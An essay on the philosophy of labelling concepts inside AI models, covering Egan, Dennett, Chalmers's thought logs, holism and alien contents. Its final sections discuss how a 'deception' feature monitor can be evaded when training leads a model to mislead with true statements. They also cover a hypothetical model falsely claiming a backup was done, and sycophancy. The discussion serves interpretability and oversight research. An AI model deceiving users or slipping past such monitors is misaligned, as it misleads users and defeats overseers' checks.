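Several philosophers accept that the facts about a system can fit more than one content, but still ascribe contents to it. They would say that we needn't worry about most of the alternatives that experiments leave open, just as someone who steers Claude with the Golden Gate Bridge feature needn't worry that the feature might represent a duplicate bridge on a distant planet. They disagree about what makes an ascription legitimate if it isn't the only correct one.

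### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan, who disagreed with Shagrir about whether content helps determine what a gate computes, thinks that a computational explanation is complete before anyone mentions what the states are about. One of her main examples is David Marr's theory of vision, from around 1980. Marr proposed that the visual system first smooths the pattern of light on the retina and then computes something like its second derivative. A simplified version skips the smoothing and takes the brightness $b_i$ at points along a line:

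$$b_{i-1} - 2b_i + b_{i+1}$$

If the brightness values are 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8, the four inner points give 0, 6, −6, 0. The result changes sign where the brightness jumps.

On Egan's view, the theory has to specify which function the mechanism computes, how it computes it, and why computing it helps the animal in its normal surroundings. In this case, it helps because sharp changes in brightness usually come from the edges of objects. Calling the mechanism an edge detector is a gloss that connects the mathematics to our question of how animals see objects. In a world where such changes mostly came from shadows, the same mechanism would compute the same function, and we could call it a shadow detector.

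The choice of gloss can depend on what someone is trying to explain. A physiologist studying the eye might gloss the frog's state as "small dark moving thing", while an ecologist studying the frog's diet might gloss it as "fly". On Egan's account, neither gloss has to be the real content.

Some labels are still unacceptable on this view. No purpose could make "coffee" a good label for the feature that fires on "coffin" and affects whether the model writes that word, because the label misdescribes the feature's causes and effects. The view also fits vision better than it fits most interpretability research. Marr had a mathematical function for which "edge detector" was a gloss. Researchers usually have no comparable function for features like the Golden Gate Bridge feature, only activating examples and steering results, so much of the explanation depends on the label.

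### Predicting a system from what it ought to do

We usually predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, then working out what it should do, without going through its code. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail. He thought the patterns that make the strategy work are real, but that two interpreters could describe them differently, each with some errors, and that there might be no further fact about who was right.

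In Dennett's example, a vending machine built to accept American quarters goes into state Q whenever it accepts a coin. If a metal slug also puts it into Q, the machine has made a mistake. Now someone moves the machine to Panama and installs it to accept quarter-balboas, which it can't distinguish from quarters. State Q now means "quarter-balboa", and it is a mistake if an American quarter triggers it. The mechanism hasn't changed. Dennett denied that there is any deeper fact about what Q really means, or about what the states in our own heads really mean.

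Dennett's intentional stance explains how people can usefully talk about a chatbot's beliefs without knowing its internals. This limits its value to interpretability researchers, who have access to the internals and want to use them. Under the intentional stance, two systems that behave identically would have the same beliefs even if one looked up every answer in a table. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, groups Dennett with other philosophers who interpret people mainly from their behaviour, and notes that such approaches have gradually fallen out of favour.

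### Representation as a tool of research

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, defends talk of representation in neuroscience without defining representation. Richmond suggests asking what the talk helps scientists do, and answers that it lets them project the structure of one domain onto another. Philosophers usually assume that explanations that appeal to representation work by attributing a special property to part of the brain, so they try to say what that property is.

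Suppose we find a computer on a beach and try to work out how it operates. If we treat its voltages as representing 1s and 0s, we can describe some of its wiring as an AND gate, predict what it will do, and check whether its parts change together as that description requires. Researchers have studied the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the positions of the sun and moon, in a similar way. They describe a pin that slides in a slot as representing the variation in the moon's apparent speed. They can use this description to work out how the pin should move, and Richmond thinks they can do so whether or not the pin represents the moon in any philosophically rigorous sense.

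We can say the same about the loop of weekday activations in Llama 3.1 8B. If we describe positions on it as days, we expect three steps on from Friday to be Monday, and we expect that the model may treat Saturday and Sunday alike. The names of the seven dwarfs would also fit the loop's shape, but they wouldn't suggest either prediction. This is a good reason to use the label "day of the week", but not yet a reason to say that the model has the concept of a weekday, which would require defending a claim about the model as well as the usefulness of a description.

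Different projects may also need different notions of representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) adds a middle case between carrying information and using it, in which a state carries information the system could use. On the loosest notion, which requires only that a state carry information, a state can have several contents at once. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a piece of texture, and none of these has to be the single correct content. This notion is sufficient for comparing how much information two layers contain.

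Information alone does not explain error, as with the state that fires on horses and on cows at night. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing glasses that flip the image. She reaches left for an object on the right, although her visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is mistaken needs a more demanding notion of content.

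### A log of a model's thoughts

Chalmers argues that safety researchers need to know more than which concepts are active in a model. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the complete proposition isn't enough either, because a model that represents that banks often refuse loans to a certain group might believe this or have it as a goal. Philosophers call beliefs, goals and probabilities propositional attitudes, and Chalmers calls the attempt to find them inside AI systems propositional interpretability.

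The long-term aim is a thought log, a running list of a system's most relevant attitudes. An entry for a chess program might record that it has the goal of winning and assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to a certain square. SAEs could at best supply a log of concepts, and researchers would still have to find out how the model combines them. Chalmers cites Feng and colleagues (2024), who used one probe for names, another for countries and a third to detect which name belonged with which country. Together, the probes let them read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

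Working out a network's attitudes from its internal states requires a theory of what gives those states their contents. Philosophers call this psychosemantics. Chalmers thinks the best theories will combine the information a state carries with the way the system uses that state. Information works well for perception but less well for concepts such as democracy. Use works better for abstract concepts, though it often leaves several contents possible. He admits that nobody has a complete theory. For cases like the duplicate bridge, he suggests logging a description that doesn't depend on the surroundings, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". The model on the distant planet would then have the same log entry.

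He also proposes a broader class of attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. This lets researchers start work before settling whether language models have beliefs, but they still need to know which contents to record.

A 2026 conference paper, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, objects that there may be no unique log of a system's attitudes to recover. If the right interpretation is the one that makes the best sense of the system's behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets of attitudes may make equally good sense of both. The log's entries would then depend partly on choices the interpreter had already made.

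For example, an AI agent that looks after a company's servers might pay up to 5 dollars for a backup. In one log, the probability of a crash is 0.1 and losing the data is as bad as losing 50 dollars. In another, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is only as bad as losing 10 dollars. Both predict the same choice, because $0.1 \times 50 = 0.5 \times 10 = 5$.

Asking the agent to bet doesn't settle the matter. Suppose it pays at most 10 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if there is a crash. This looks like a probability of 0.1. But the second log fits too if a dollar is worth 0.2 units to the agent after a crash and 1.8 units otherwise. The ticket is then worth $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, and a dollar paid now costs, on average, $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1.8 = 1$. In general, if $p(s)$ is the probability of a situation $s$ and $u(a, s)$ is the value of doing $a$ in it, then

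$$\sum_s p(s)\, u(a, s) = \sum_s p'(s) \left[ \frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}\, u(a, s) \right]$$

for any other probabilities $p'$, as long as none of the probabilities is zero. The square brackets contain a new set of values that makes up for the change, so every choice stays the same.

These two logs really conflict, and a company would want to know whether its agent expects a crash. Researchers can examine the agent's internal states to help decide between them. If they find a state that has the value 0.1 when a tenth of similar servers crash, and that rises when the agent reads about more crashes, they have a good reason to prefer the first log, assuming that beliefs generally follow the evidence. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* asks defenders of such interpretations to justify additional constraints like this assumption, which is not very controversial.

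Other choices would remain, such as whether to write "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part" throughout. Donald Davidson, who developed the idea of interpreting a speaker from scratch, compared choices like this to measuring in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where different numbers describe the same temperature. If all the remaining logs differ only in this way, having more than one does little harm. The objection is serious only where two logs disagree about something we would act on.

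### Approximate contents

A thought log also seems to require that each state have a content of its own, which holists about meaning deny. Grindrod has argued that language models suggest a holistic picture, in which "king" gets its meaning from its relations to "queen", "prince" and all the other words. Two models can capture the same meaning in spaces with different numbers of dimensions if the word has the same nearest neighbours in both.

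SAE features seem to conflict with this view, because a model might build the meaning of "king" from separate features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader", each with a meaning that doesn't depend on other words. Grindrod replies that features aren't parts of an activation's meaning just because we can rebuild the activation from them. If we print every English word on its own sheet and cut each sheet into ten strips, many strips will be interchangeable, but no strip is part of what a word means.

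The features also look unlike the parts of a definition. Grindrod examined which features fired on "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick* about growing grim around the mouth. One responded to forms of "grow", another to words ending in "-ing", a third seemed to predict words like "me" and "myself", and a fourth responded to verbs involving the body. Together they describe the word's role in the sentence fairly well, but the first already captures most of the word's meaning. Grindrod concludes that holism survives provided that the features are countable. This condition is not trivial, because the list of features depends heavily on the SAE.

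If holism is right, we should expect labels to be approximately correct at best. Suppose eight of the ten nearest neighbours of "bridge" are the same in two models. The word then means nearly the same in both, and a little more training will change its meaning slightly instead of replacing it. Allowing for similar meanings makes holism easier to accept, but this similarity is only between two sets of relations. "Bridge" would have exactly the same neighbours in a model trained on English\*, the imaginary language with the same texts and different meanings, so comparing neighbours can't distinguish its meaning in English from its meaning in English\*.

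An approximation is harder to judge if the model's content has no human counterpart. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think an AI system could have such content. They imagine one that searches medical records, weather data and much else to find out why people in some town are dying younger. It finds a factor present in certain hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor may be an unknown disease, which we could simply name, or something that doesn't fit into categories like "disease".

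Cappelen and Dever's examples from real networks are less convincing. When researchers had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, it connected one neuron with truth, skin or sun. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this neuron may represent something humans have no concept for, but concede that the label alone doesn't establish this. The superposition hypothesis offers a more mundane explanation, that a single neuron was the wrong unit to label.

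They also discuss how we could handle alien contents. One option is to find a similar or overlapping human content. "I am in pain" reports a pain while "ouch" expresses it, so they don't mean quite the same thing, but a listener who treats them as equivalent will usually understand well enough. Another option is to invent a word that means "whatever the system detects when its red light flashes". Like "entry 31,164,353", this word would name the content without helping us understand it.

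An approximate label is most likely to fail in unusual cases. Cappelen and Dever consider a rule that forbids an AI system from injuring people. If the system's closest concept to "injury" covers cuts and broken bones but not damage that appears years later, the system could follow the rule under its own concept and still cause delayed damage that we meant to forbid.

### Concepts without a state of their own

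Even an approximate label has to apply to something in the model. According to the strong feature hypothesis, everything a model represents has its own direction in activation space, and each direction has a meaning that a person could understand. If this were true, a complete list of features would describe everything the model represents, and researchers could search the list for dangerous features.

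An example from Dennett causes trouble for this idea. A programmer complained to him that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful for predicting the program's moves, but nothing in the program corresponded to that thought. This could happen if a program prefers positions in which its pieces can move to many squares. A queen can't move at the start of a game but can reach 27 squares from the middle of an empty board, so the program will tend to bring its queen out early, though it has no variable for doing so. Failing to find such a variable wouldn't show that the tendency was absent.

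There is also a general reason to expect such cases. Even if a model recognised Arabic by activating an Arabic feature, it would need some way to detect when to activate that feature. Eventually, this must involve a process that works without a further state standing for Arabic. If some processing works this way, then some abilities or goals may not produce a state that we can easily label.

Cappelen and Dever make a similar point with the example of a speaker whose brain contains a complete set of grammatical rules but who normally produces sentences using quick shortcuts. Her brain occasionally checks the shortcuts against the rules and corrects them. They argue that she follows the rules, although a scan of her brain while she is speaking would find only the shortcuts. They conclude that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for showing that a system has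 a certain thought.

None of this counts against the features researchers have found. The model that answered 6 after they replaced "spider" with "ant" had a state that it used to work out the number of legs. The objection is to the idea that all of a model's concepts must be like this. Researchers can also make the reverse mistake of inferring a thought from a feature. Chalmers discusses a feature labelled "sycophancy", which fires when the model flatters its user. People can flatter without thinking about flattery or even having the concept, so the feature may indicate a habit rather than a thought.

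### What each use of a label requires

Steering requires the least from a concept attribution. Someone who turns down a "deception" feature needs to know how this changes the model's answers, including effects the label doesn't describe. If the model becomes more truthful and otherwise works as before, it doesn't matter for this purpose whether the feature represents deception or something that usually accompanies it.

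For prediction, the label has to hold up in the situations where someone will rely on it. Monitoring is a kind of prediction, but the same label can be good enough for one way of monitoring and useless for another. Suppose a "deception" feature really responds to false statements that the model makes to its user. It misses cases in which the model misleads the user by carefully selecting true statements. In 10,000 conversations, we might find:

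| Kind of conversation | Number | Feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9,900 | 99 |
| Misleading, with false statements | 90 | 90 |
| Misleading, with only true statements | 10 | 0 |

A company that wants to find examples of deception can have its staff read the 189 conversations in which the feature fires. They will find 90 of the 100 deceptive conversations while reading less than 2% of the total. About half of the 189 are false alarms, but these only add reading time. The label is accurate enough for this job, even though it misdescribes what the feature represents.

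Suppose the company then trains the model to keep the feature inactive, and treats that inactivity as evidence that the model is honest. Training could achieve this by making the model honest, or by making it replace false statements with misleading true ones. In the second case, all 100 conversations would still be deceptive, but the feature would fire in none of them. The original 90% success rate can't be used to determine which happened, because the company measured it on a mix of cases that training has since changed. A label used for this purpose has to remain correct even when training pushes the model towards the exceptions. And if the model can deceive without any discrete state for deception, even a perfectly labelled feature could be inactive while the model deceives.

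To accuse a model of lying, researchers also need to know something about the content of its internal states. Suppose a model tells a user that it has backed up her files when it hasn't. If it represents the backup as complete, it has made a mistake, and if it represents the backup as missing, it has probably lied. Researchers might find a state that could mean either "there is no backup" or "the records show no backup". They don't have to choose between these readings, because on both the model told her something that conflicted with its own information. But if the state could also mean "users often ask about missing backups", they have to rule that reading out, because the model may then have had no information that the backup was missing.
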